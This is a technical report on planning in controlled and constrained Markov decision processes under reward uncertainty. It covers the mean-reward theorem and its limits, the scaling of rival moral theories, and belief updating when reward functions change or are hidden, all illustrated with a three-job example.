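# Planning in controlled and constrained Markov processes when the reward function is uncertain

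## Markov processes without a reward function

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes repeated decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the current state, the process moves at random to a next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. MDPs are standard in operations research and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards.

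If the agent knows every part of the model, established methods such as value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Often, however, nobody can specify the reward function with confidence. The theory of planning under reward uncertainty covers how the agent should act when it knows the states, actions and transition probabilities but knows the reward function only partly or not at all.

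### The controlled Markov process

A controlled Markov process (CMP) is what remains of an MDP without its reward function. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Sparse reward processes*, builds it from three things: a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition kernel, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, add a distribution for the starting state and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, keep the starting distribution and leave the discount factor outside the process. Little hangs on this, although a discount factor does express how much the agent cares about later rewards, and so one could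 as well count it as part of the objective. With all five items the process is the tuple

(S, A, P, μ, γ)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, μ the distribution of the starting state and γ the discount factor.

A reward function R, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, turns the process into an MDP. The same process with a different R is a different MDP, and so a different planning problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also let the reward depend on the next state, but not on the history of the process.

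In this report, as in all four of these papers, CMP stands for "controlled Markov process", not "constrained Markov process". A CMP is an MDP without a reward function. A constrained MDP has a reward function and also one or more cost functions, and the policy must keep each expected total cost within a stated limit. The reward can be uncertain in either setting, and this report covers both.

### The three-job example

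An agent in a start state has four possible actions. It can wait, which gives no reward and leaves it in the same state, or it can take job A, B or C, which gives a reward immediately and ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9 per wait, so a reward of 10 is worth 9 after one wait and 8.1 after two. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor form a controlled Markov process (CMP). The reward function could be either R1 or R2, and the agent assigns each a probability of 1/2.

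| Action | Effect | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Agent stays at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Job A | Process ends | 10 | 0 |
| Job B | Process ends | 0 | 6 |
| Job C | Process ends | 4 | 4 |

An agent that knew R1 was right would take A at once and collect 10, while one that knew R2 was right would take B at once and collect 6. Job C comes second under both. But the agent has to choose without knowing which column applies.

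### Policies, returns and occupancy

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what it has seen. Papers allow different kinds of policy. Abel and colleagues allow only a fixed action for each state, Mutti and colleagues allow probabilities that depend on the current state, and Dimitrakakis allows policies that depend on the whole sequence of past states. An agent that can learn about its reward needs memory, although memory doesn't help an agent that plans for a single known reward function in an ordinary MDP.

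The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. Since chance affects the return, planners compare policies by their expected return,

J(π, R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

for a policy π and a reward function R.

There is a second way to write this quantity, and much of the theory rests on it. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, and let later occasions count for less:

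f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the occupancy measure of the policy; Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call it the occupancy frequency. To get from f to the return, start with a single step. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of that state and action times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add over all t, and exchange the order of the two sums. The discounted probabilities then collect into f, and

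J(π, R) = Σ f(s, a) · R(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. Mutti and colleagues multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ, which makes it a probability distribution, and divide by 1 − γ again when they compute the return. The content is the same.

The reward function appears in this formula once, and to the first power. For a given policy the expected return is therefore linear in the reward:

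J(π, p·R1 + (1 − p)·R2) = p·J(π, R1) + (1 − p)·J(π, R2)

Planning with the mean reward depends on this identity, which holds only for a fixed policy. The return of the *best* policy is not linear in R, because the best policy may change when R does. The identity also requires that the agent's observations not depend on which reward function is right. An agent that sees its rewards as they arrive and adjusts its actions will behave differently under R1 and R2, so it will have a different occupancy measure for each.

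Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The discounted number of visits to a state has to equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it from elsewhere (or from itself):

Σₐ f(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ f(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

Oh and Kim use the fact that any non-negative f that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The set of all valid occupancy measures therefore describes everything the agent can bring about, and it does not depend on the reward. Solving an MDP means finding the point in this set where Σ f·R is largest. This is a linear program because the constraints and the objective are both linear. A different reward function changes the objective but not the set, whereas a cost limit in a constrained MDP removes part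 of the set.

In the three-job example the start state is the only one that matters, and the flow equation reduces to

0.1·f(wait) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) = 1

Each discounted unit of waiting reduces the discounted number of jobs done by 0.1. The solutions form a tetrahedron whose four corners are the policies of waiting forever, taking A at once, taking B at once and taking C at once. Every other policy is a mixture of these. For example, the plan of waiting twice and then doing job A has an f(wait) of 1.9, because the first wait counts 1 and the second 0.9, and an f(A) of 0.81. It returns 8.1 under R1 and nothing under R2. Dividing these f values by their total, 2.71, gives a memoryless policy that waits with probability about 0.70 at every step and takes A with probability about 0.30. This policy behaves quite differently from the original plan but has the same occupancy measure, and so the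 same expected return under any reward function.

When the reward function is uncertain, a policy has one expected return for each candidate reward function. With two candidates, taking A at once yields the returns (10, 0), taking B yields (0, 6), taking C yields (4, 4), and waiting forever yields (0, 0). None of the first three pairs is at least as good as another under both candidates, so the agent needs a criterion as well as a model to choose among them.

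### Two forms of reward uncertainty

The agent's uncertainty can take the form of a probability distribution over reward functions or a set of candidates without probabilities. The example has a distribution, which assigns probability 1/2 to each of R1 and R2. Without those probabilities, it would have only the set {R1, R2}.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the probabilistic form. They treat the reward function as a random variable, usually through a distribution over its parameters, which may be the weights on a list of known features or the weights of a neural network. This distribution is rarely available as a formula, so a sampling procedure typically draws reward functions from it. The computation then uses a finite list of candidates with a probability for each, as in the three-job example but on a larger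 scale.

A set of possible reward functions can be a finite list or a region. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, use a list of models that share states, actions and decision times but may differ in rewards, transition probabilities and starting distribution. Oh and Kim use a region. They treat a reward function as a vector with one entry per state and action, and allow every vector that satisfies a system of linear inequalities, written {r : Ar ≤ b}. Conditions such as "the reward for job A is at most 10" or "the reward for job C is at least the reward for waiting" can be written directly as rows of that system.

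Whether the candidate reward functions form a list or a region can affect which actions might be best. Suppose the agent considers R1, R2 and every reward function on the straight line between them. The point three eighths of the way from R2 to R1 gives rewards of 3.75 for A, 3.75 for B and 4 for C. Job C is the best action there, though it is best under neither R1 nor R2.

A distribution over reward functions holds more information than a set of them, so specifying one requires more knowledge. Without probabilities, the agent cannot compute a mean reward and must use another criterion. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Regan and Boutilier accept this and count the loss bound from their worst-case approach as an advantage over Bayesian methods, which give an expected value that depends on a prior.

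### Where the uncertainty comes from

Bare sets of reward functions mostly come from imprecise specification. A person writing a reward function by hand can often give ranges and comparisons but no exact figures. Abel and colleagues repeat a complaint from earlier work that it is hard to put a dollar cost on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Oh and Kim consider rewards harder to specify than transition probabilities, which one can at least estimate from data. Distributions over reward functions mostly come from inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and infers the reward function that the person seems to pursue. A Bayesian version of the method returns a distribution, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Javed and colleagues list other sources of distributions: stated preferences between demonstrations, experience with earlier tasks,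 and a hand-written reward function taken as evidence of what its author wanted (inverse reward design).

The reward can also be uncertain because no task has been set yet. Park and Levine study an agent that builds a predictive model of a CMP before receiving several reward functions, which it must optimize without further practice. In Dimitrakakis's sparse reward process, an opponent picks and reveals a new payoff function at the start of each stage, while the agent is still learning how the environment works. Mutti and colleagues reduce the agent's policies to a finite set that still covers, to within a given tolerance, the state-action distributions the original policies could produce. They do so without a reward because any of those distributions might turn out to be the useful one. In these cases, the agent may have a distribution over future tasks, a set of possible tasks, or little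 more than the knowledge that a task will come.

The second part of Silver's (1963) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, covers processes with known transition probabilities and uncertain rewards. Silver put prior distributions on the rewards and updated them by Bayes' rule. The usual starting point for MDPs with imprecise rewards is White and El-Deib (1986), *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*. In their model, the reward depends on a fixed parameter. The agent knows only that it lies in a given set, and learns nothing more about it once the process begins. White and El-Deib looked for all the policies that are optimal for at least one value of the parameter, rather than a single best policy. According to Oh and Kim, most later work on robust planning was about uncertain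 transition probabilities, or about both transitions and rewards, and a series of papers on rewards alone began only around 2009.

Both forms share the assumption that the right reward function is among the candidates. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no reward function of the ordinary kind exists. One of their cases has two states with two actions in each. Suppose a designer accepts three of the four policies and rejects only the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward function that makes all three acceptable policies optimal must make both actions equally good in each state, which makes the rejected policy optimal too. If a designer's wishes are like this, no list of candidates contains a reward function that expresses them, however long the list is and however carefully someone chooses the probabilities.

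### Uncertainty and noise

Rewards can be random even in a fully known MDP. For example, a machine may earn a different amount each day, with a distribution that its owner has measured for years. This randomness requires no new theory if the agent cares only about expected return, because one can replace the random reward in each state with its expectation, as Dimitrakakis does in passing. Reward uncertainty here means not knowing which reward function is right, and it remains after this averaging. Javed and colleagues call the randomness in the process "aleatoric" and the ignorance "epistemic", which are the customary terms.

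The practical test of whether an agent is uncertain about the average reward, and not just receiving noisy rewards, is whether an observation changes what it expects next. Silver's calculations illustrate this. Suppose that a reward follows an exponential distribution whose rate is unknown, and that the agent's prior for the rate is a gamma distribution with parameters v and w. The expected reward is then w/(v − 1). After k observed rewards that add up to T, it is (w + T)/(v + k − 1). With v = 3 and w = 20, the agent expects 10, and a single observed reward of 4 lowers that to 8. If the agent had known from the beginning that the rate was 1/10, it would have expected 10 both before and after the observation, and the low reward would have been due to chance. In Silver's model, each reward is noisy and the average is also unknown.

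In the three-job example the two can look alike. Consider a variant in which everyone knows that job A pays 10 or 0 depending on a fair coin tossed when the agent takes the job. An agent that takes A straight away faces the same gamble in the variant as in the original. But in the original the coin has already been tossed, so somebody could tell the agent the result before it chooses, and waiting to hear it might be worthwhile even at a discount of 0.9 per step. In the variant there is no result to learn until the agent takes the job.

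## Planning for the average reward

If an agent can learn nothing about the reward function until it has finished acting, its uncertainty has the same effect as noise in the reward. An agent that maximises expected return should then plan as if the mean reward were the true one.

### The theorem and its proof

Let R be a random reward function and R̄ its mean, so that R̄(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a) for each state and action. For any policy π with occupancy measure f,

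E[ J(π, R) ] = E[ Σ f(s, a) · R(s, a) ]

= Σ f(s, a) · R̄(s, a) = J(π, R̄)

The first line expresses the return in terms of the occupancy measure f. The second moves f outside the expectation, because f does not depend on which reward function is right. For every policy, the expected return over the candidate reward functions equals the return under their average, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. We can therefore average the candidates and run an ordinary MDP solver once.

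The proof holds for any set of allowed policies. So in a constrained MDP with known costs, the agent chooses the policy that is best for R̄ among those that satisfy the cost limits.

In the three-job example the mean payoffs are 5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The agent takes A, although A pays nothing half the time. A also minimises expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward function. The best policy earns 10 under one candidate reward function and 6 under the other, an average of 8, so the expected regret is 3 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C.

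Planning for the mean reward can lead to a different choice than planning for the most probable reward. Suppose R1 has probability 0.45. R2 is then more probable, and B is the best job under R2, but the mean payoffs of A, B and C are 4.5, 3.3 and 4, so the agent should still take A. If the probability of R1 is between 1/3 and 2/5, the compromise, C, has the highest mean payoff.

Compromises of this kind are common. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that must book a flight for its owner, Alice. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Alice's statements suggest a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, which favours the $9 flight. Her past choices suggest 9 per dollar and 1 per hour, which favours the $1 flight. If the assistant considers the two equally likely, the mean penalty is 5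 per dollar and 5 per hour, and the $2 flight is best. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors would have the assistant ask Alice before it books, and the theorem applies only if it can't ask her.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved the result for reward functions inferred from an expert's behaviour. They write the values of a policy in all states as (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is the policy's transition matrix. This is linear in R, and the rest of the proof is as above. Their program plans with the average of a sample of these reward functions, which avoids a difficult direct search for the policy with the smallest expected loss.

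Their theorem combines the losses in all states with a p-norm, and their claim that the mean reward gives the best policy for every p is too broad. It holds for p = 1, which adds the losses, and for a single start state. Suppose instead that there are two start states, each with jobs X and Y. In the first, X gives a reward of 11 under R2 and Y gives 10 under R1; in the second, X gives 11 under R1 and Y gives 10 under R2. All other rewards are zero. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, the mean reward favours X in both states. That policy always loses 10 in one state and nothing in the other, so for p = 2 the loss is always 10. Choosing Y in the first state and X in the second loses nothing under R1 and about 14.9 under R2, an average of 7.4. The theorem about expected return is unaffected.

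*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem for state spaces that may be infinite, showing that a policy is optimal for the random reward if and only if it is optimal for the mean reward. The proof assumes bounded returns to justify exchanging the average over reward functions with the average over the agent's trajectories. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues need the theorem because they train a neural network to predict rewards from human behaviour by minimising squared error. The prediction with the least expected squared error is the conditional mean of the reward, and by the theorem a planner needs only this mean.

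They also show that if the estimated reward is within δ of the true mean in every state, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 20δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A small δ requires an accurate estimate in every state. In their simulated robot tasks, most failures came from gaps in the training data, where the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places and the robot's policy exploited these errors.

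### Breaking the premises

The theorem has four premises:

- no information about the reward reaches the agent while it can still change its actions;
- the agent's objective is linear in the return;
- the reward function is independent of the transitions;
- the candidate reward functions share a common scale.

Planning for the mean reward can fail when the agent can learn which reward function is right. Suppose the agent will learn this if it waits one step. It can then take A under R1 and B under R2, for an expected return of 0.9 × (10 + 6)/2 = 7.2. Taking A immediately has an expected return of 5, so the agent should wait. An agent that plans for the mean reward would never do so, because waiting earns nothing under either candidate.

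A planner can also arrive at 7.2 by mistake, if it computes the best achievable return from each action under each candidate reward function and averages those returns instead of averaging the rewards. Waiting then looks better than any job, even if nobody will reveal the true reward function. The agent repeats this calculation at every step, so it waits forever.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes the same problem in a setting where the candidate reward functions are rival moral theories and the probability of each is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory. In one of their tests, the agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to a guard. The utilitarian reward depends only on how many people are harmed, while the deontological reward penalises the lie and, much more heavily,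 the push. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the value estimates for each theory by ordinary Q-learning, the agent often lied to the guard and then did not push the man, which is a poor result under both theories. This happened because the utilitarian values were estimated as if the push would follow the lie. The remedy is to estimate every value under the policy the agent will actually follow.

The second premise fails if the agent cares about something other than the average return. If it values a return x at √x, then A is worth half of √10, or about 1.58, while C is worth 2. It should take C, and so should an agent that needs at least 4 to pay a bill. Such an agent is risk-averse and needs to know more than the mean reward to plan.

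For the third premise, suppose that job A is open with probability 1/2, and that an agent that goes to a closed job gets nothing and cannot try another. If whether A is open is independent of the reward function, A is worth 2.5 (half of 5), and C is better. But if A is open exactly when R1 is right, A yields 10 half the time, so it is worth 5 and is better than C. A planner that averages the rewards and the transitions separately calculates 2.5 for A in both cases. The lists of models that Steimle et al. use can vary both together, so the theorem doesn't apply to them in general. If the transitions are uncertain but independent of the reward, the agent can still use the mean reward, though it generally can't also average the transitions.

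### Candidates on different scales

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Multiply every reward in R2 by 3. An agent that knew R2 was right would behave exactly as before, because the new function ranks all policies, and all gambles between them, in the same order. The mean payoff of B, however, rises from 3 to 9, and B becomes the choice. In fact any of the three jobs can come out best:

| R2 multiplied by | Mean payoff of A | Mean payoff of B | Mean payoff of C | Choice |
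|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1.75 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | C |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 | B |

Shifting the zero point of a candidate reward function does not change which policy is chosen. For example, adding 1 to the reward for each job and 0.1 to the reward for each wait under R2 raises every policy's return under R2 by exactly 1, by the flow equation. Every policy's expected return then rises by 1/2, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying both candidates by the same positive number also preserves the ranking, so only the ratio between their units matters.

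If R1 and R2 are both in dollars, tripling R2 means that B pays 18 dollars instead of 6. That is a different hypothesis about the world, and the agent should respond to it. Rewards inferred from behaviour have no such unit. Ramachandran and Amir get a unit from their model of the expert. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the best long-run return available after that action and α expresses confidence in the expert. Tripling the rewards has the same effect on these probabilities as tripling α, so the size of the inferred rewards depends partly on how reliable the modeller assumes the expert to be.

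Moral theories are the extreme case, because there is no agreed way to weigh the number of people harmed against a penalty for causing harm. In Ecoffet and Lehman's simplest trolley problem, the agent can divert the trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward is minus the number harmed, and the deontological reward is −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. With equal credences, the mean reward favours diverting when the group has more than two people. Changing the deontological penalty to −10 leaves that theory's preferences the same, but the mean reward then favours diverting only when the group has more than eleven people.

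Ecoffet and Lehman argue that each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, however large or small the numbers it assigns, so they turn to voting. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any deterministic voting rule that doesn't just follow one fixed voter will sometimes pick an option when every voter prefers another, or change its choice between two options because a third becomes available.

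Their first method, Nash voting, represents each theory with a separately trained sub-agent. The sub-agents have equal budgets to spend on votes for or against actions, and the program weights each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory. Rescaling a theory's rewards does not change its sub-agent's best strategy. But when there is only one decision, each sub-agent does best by spending its whole budget, however little is at stake for it, so the agent takes the action that is best under the theory with the higher credence. In the three-job example, an agent with credence 0.51 in R1 would take A, one with credence 0.49 would take B, and neither would take C. Ecoffet and Lehman found this lack of compromise in their tests, and training was often unstable.

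Their second method, variance voting, keeps the weighted sum but first puts the candidates on a standard scale. The agent picks the action a with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) the expected return under that theory, μᵢ(s) the average of Qᵢ over the actions, and σᵢ the square root of its variance over the actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. With σᵢ held fixed, this is the mean-reward method again with different weights. For the three jobs (leaving waiting aside), the standard deviations are 4.1 under R1 and 2.5 under R2. Dividing each payoff by the matching figure and averaging gives 1.22 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.29 for C. The agent takes C, and multiplying R2 by 3 changes nothing.

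A drawback of normalising by the standard deviation is that options nobody wants can affect the choice. Adding a job D with a reward of −40 under R1 and −1 under R2, the worst job under both, raises the standard deviation under R1 to 19.7. This reduces the influence of R1, and the scores become 0.25 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.80 for C, so the agent now takes B. The plain mean reward would still have picked A. Ecoffet and Lehman show the same effect by adding a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem. The agent never takes this action, but its presence makes the agent divert the trolley less often. They also construct a case in which the method never settles, because the variances depend on the policy and choosing either of two actions makes the method favour the other. If the original numbers did share a unit, normalising them also discards information about the stakes.

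A lottery avoids the scale problem too. The agent picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and takes the action that the theory ranks highest. This rule also never picks C. But if the agent repeats the lottery at every step, over a long enough run it will act on even a theory with credence 0.001, which could cause an outcome that is disastrous according to every other theory.

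The remaining option is to find the missing exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people for values on a common scale, or asking what the agent should do under uncertainty and inferring the scale from the answers. If a trusted adviser said that C was the right job at equal probabilities, the multiplier for R2 would have to lie between 1.5 and 2. Only this approach leaves the theorem fully intact, but it requires a common scale to exist and people's answers to reveal it.

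### Does the mean discard the uncertainty?

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer a distribution over reward functions from one that a designer wrote by hand. In their grid world, the designer considers only dirt, grass and targets, but they then test the robot on maps that are 5% lava. The training maps had no lava, so they provide no evidence about its reward. They object that planning with the mean "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". They plan for the worst of a sample of reward functions instead, and their robot avoids lava far more often than one that takes the designer's reward literally. They did not test a robot that planned for the mean, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare.

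The objection is right that the mean reward does not depend on the spread of the distribution, but it does depend on the size and probability of a bad outcome. If R2 gave −10 for job A instead of 0, the mean reward of A would fall to 0 and even a risk-neutral agent would take C. A robot that plans with the mean reward drives through lava if its distribution makes lava about as likely to be good as bad, by similar amounts, and this is the correct decision for a risk-neutral agent with those beliefs. A designer who thinks that unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous can put this into the distribution, and the robot will then avoid such terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning has a drawback too, since it would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

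Krasheninnikov and colleagues keep expected return as the objective, but uncertainty still plays a large role because their agent can learn more about the reward as it acts. The agent therefore has reason to gather information and to avoid actions that would rule out options it may want later. In their example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake before it knows what colour its owners want the walls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to making good use of their distribution over reward functions. Both proposals drop the assumption that the agent learns nothing more about the reward, and neither requires the agent to be risk-averse.

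## Fixed and changing reward uncertainty

Observing a reward helps an agent only to the extent that it provides information about future rewards. If the reward function is fixed, the agent can learn it once and rely on it afterwards. If the reward function changes, earlier observations may be partly or wholly out of date, and the agent needs a model of the changes as well as a set of candidate reward functions.

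### Four cases

Let rₜ be the reward function in force at step t, and R1, …, Rn the candidates. The literature makes four main assumptions about the sequence r₁, r₂, and so on:

- fixed reward: chance picks one candidate before the first step, Ri with probability p(i), and that candidate holds throughout;
- independent draws: chance picks again at every step, with the same probabilities p(i), whatever came before;
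- Markov switching: chance picks the first reward function with probabilities p(i), and if Ri is in force at one step, Rj is in force at the next with probability q(i, j);
- arbitrary sequence: an opponent, or an environment that nobody has a model of, picks rₜ at each step, and the agent has no probabilities for the choice.

A fixed reward is Markov switching with q(i, i) = 1 for every i. Independent draws are Markov switching with q(i, j) = p(j) for every i, so the next reward function does not depend on the current one. In all three probabilistic cases, the agent's actions do not affect the reward function, and an agent that can alter its own reward faces a different problem.

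A similar distinction applies when the agent has a set of candidate reward functions without probabilities, because a worst-case planner must decide whether its imagined opponent chooses from the set once or at every step. The distinction also arises in sensitivity analysis, which examines how errors in the estimated rewards affect the best policy. *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) treats parameters that stay the same over time separately from those that vary.

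### Updating the belief

Let bₜ(i) be the agent's belief, before it observes anything at step t, that Ri is in force at that step. Let Lᵢ(o) be the probability of observation o if Ri is in force, given the agent's state and action. Under Markov switching the new belief is

bₜ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ q(i, j) · bₜ(i) · Lᵢ(o) / Σₖ bₜ(k) · Lₖ(o)

The agent first applies Bayes' rule to the reward function that was in force when it made the observation, and then allows for a switch before the next step. With a fixed reward there is no switch to allow for, and only Bayes' rule remains:

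bₜ₊₁(i) = bₜ(i) · Lᵢ(o) / Σₖ bₜ(k) · Lₖ(o)

With independent draws the observation drops out altogether:

bₜ₊₁(i) = p(i)

In the three-job example, suppose an adviser names the current reward function at each step and is right with probability 0.8. The agent starts with a belief of 1/2 in R1 and hears "R1" twice. If the reward function is fixed, the belief rises to 0.80 and then to 0.94. If it is drawn independently at each step, the belief is 0.80 after each message, because the first message gives no information about the second reward function. If it switches with probability 0.1 per step, the belief falls from 0.80 to 0.74 between the messages, and the second message raises it to 0.92. With more "R1" messages, the belief would approach 1 under a fixed reward function, but would never exceed about 0.96 at this rate of switching, because the reward function may have just switched.

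The rule for independent draws assumes that the agent knows the probabilities p(i). If it doesn't, past draws give information about them. The draws change from step to step but p stays fixed, and the agent updates its belief about p by Bayes' rule.

### What the difference does to a plan

A risk-neutral agent that observes nothing can ignore the distinction and plan for the mean reward at each step. If R1 and R2 each have probability 1/2 at every step, it takes A whether the reward is fixed or not. (The spread of returns does differ. Ten A jobs in a row pay 100 or nothing under a fixed reward, while under independent draws they pay 50 on average with a standard deviation of about 16.)

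The rate at which the reward function changes matters once the agent can observe the function before acting. Suppose the agent sees the current reward function, chooses a job, and is paid one step later. The reward function switches in the meantime with probability e, and for simplicity the pay is not discounted for this step. If the agent has seen R1, the expected pay is 10(1 − e) for job A, 6e for B and 4 for C. If it has seen R2, the expected pay is 10e for A, 6(1 − e) for B and 4 for C.

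| Switching probability e | Best job after seeing R1 | Best job after seeing R2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, worth 10 | B, worth 6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | A, worth 9 | B, worth 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | A, worth 7.5 | B, worth 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | A, worth 5 | A, worth 5 | 5 |
| 1 | B, worth 6 | A, worth 10 | 8 |

An agent that doesn't look gets 5 in every row. With a look, the expected payoff is 8(1 − e) for e up to 1/3. Between 1/3 and 0.4, an agent that has seen R2 prefers the compromise, C. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agent takes A whatever it has seen, so looking has no value. Above 0.6 the payoff rises again, and at e = 1 the reward function always alternates, so an agent that has seen it once can predict it at every later step. An observation is therefore valuable to the extent that it helps the agent predict the reward, even if the reward changes.

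An observation of a changing reward function also becomes less reliable over time, while an observation of a fixed one does not. If the function has n chances to switch after the agent observes it and before the agent collects the reward, the probability that it differs from the one the agent saw is (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. With a switch probability of e = 0.1, this exceeds 0.4 at the eighth step, and from then on the agent does as well by ignoring the observation.

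A changing reward can even be an advantage. Suppose that each job in the example instead gives its reward at once, according to the reward function the agent has just seen, and that the agent can still wait at a discount of 0.9. If the reward is fixed, an agent that sees R2 gains nothing by waiting, so it takes B, and its expected return over both cases is 8. If the reward function can switch, the agent may do better to wait for R1. Waiting for R1 has an expected return of 9e/(0.1 + 0.9e) from the moment the agent sees R2, which exceeds 6 when e is greater than 1/6. The expected return over both cases rises to about 9.1 with independent draws (e = 0.5) and to 9.5 if the reward function always switches (e = 1). Waiting helps here because the reward itself may improve, not because it gives the agent information it could use on a fixed reward.

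### Hidden modes

Often the agent can't see which reward function is in force and has to infer it. Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced a standard model of this, the hidden-mode MDP, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It consists of several MDPs, or modes, with the same states and actions, and a Markov chain that switches between them. The agent sees the state but not the mode. Their example is lift control in an office building, with separate modes for the morning rush, the evening rush and the rest of the day. The lifts' actions can't change the mode, though a staff meeting may. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same structure, with rewards and transition probabilities that depend on an environment state the agent cannot observe.

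A hidden-mode MDP is a kind of POMDP, a decision process with a partly hidden state, because one can treat each pair of mode and state as a single hidden state. With M modes, N states and K actions, a general POMDP on these pairs has M²N²K transition probabilities, while the hidden-mode model has only N²MK + M², because the agent's actions don't affect how the mode changes. Choi and his co-authors compared the two on a road where traffic from two directions shares one lane. With 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters instead of 1,152. A learning algorithm written for the hidden-mode form recovered the model from less data and in less time than one for general POMDPs. It could also handle several hundred states with a few modes, where the general algorithm didn't finish in reasonable time. For planning, *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi,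 Zhang and Yeung, 2001) reports that exploiting the same structure reduces time and memory by several orders of magnitude. Finding an optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known for the worst case.

The fixed case has a similar formulation. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a hidden-model MDP, in which the true MDP is one of a finite list and never changes. The agent again observes the state but not the model. The candidate MDPs share a cost function and differ in their transitions, but the construction also allows them to differ in their rewards instead.

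Where the modes differ only in their rewards, the usual belief update needs a correction. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, write it as

μ′(m′) = (1/K) Σₘ C(m, m′) · Tₘ(s, a, s′) · μ(m)

where μ is the belief over modes, C(m, m′) the probability of moving from mode m to mode m′, Tₘ(s, a, s′) the transition probability in mode m, and K (here) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The evidence in this formula is the state the agent moves to. If every mode has the same transition probabilities, the factor Tₘ is the same for all m and cancels, leaving only the allowance for switches. In the three-job example the belief would then drift back to 1/2 from wherever it started, for any e strictly between 0 and 1. The agent has to observe its rewards, or some other signal of them, and the probability of that signal in each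 mode has to go into the formula. In their version of the lift problem the opposite holds, since the penalty for an unsatisfied user is the same in every mode and only the pattern of calls differs.

Hadoux and colleagues also object to how a Markov chain represents the duration of a mode. If the switching probability is constant, durations have a geometric distribution, so the shortest duration is always the most likely. For example, if a lift controller decides every second and rush hours last two hours on average, about 8% of rush hours in the model end within ten minutes. Their alternative draws a duration when a mode begins and counts it down, which allows any distribution of durations. Splitting each mode into a separate mode for each possible number of remaining steps turns this model into an ordinary hidden-mode MDP, but the number of modes then grows with the longest duration and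 is infinite if durations have no upper limit.

### A new reward announced at each stage

The agent may instead learn its current reward function before it acts, but not the later ones. In Dimitrakakis's sparse reward process, an opponent announces a new payoff function at the start of each stage, while the dynamics stay the same. A payoff function gives each sequence of states a number between 0 and 1, and each stage has a fixed probability of ending at each step. The agent tries to minimise its total regret over all stages.

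If the agent knows the dynamics, uncertainty about future rewards does not hurt it in this setting, because its actions in one stage do not affect the next. It can solve each stage as an ordinary MDP. In the three-job example, it would take A whenever the opponent announces R1 and B whenever the opponent announces R2.

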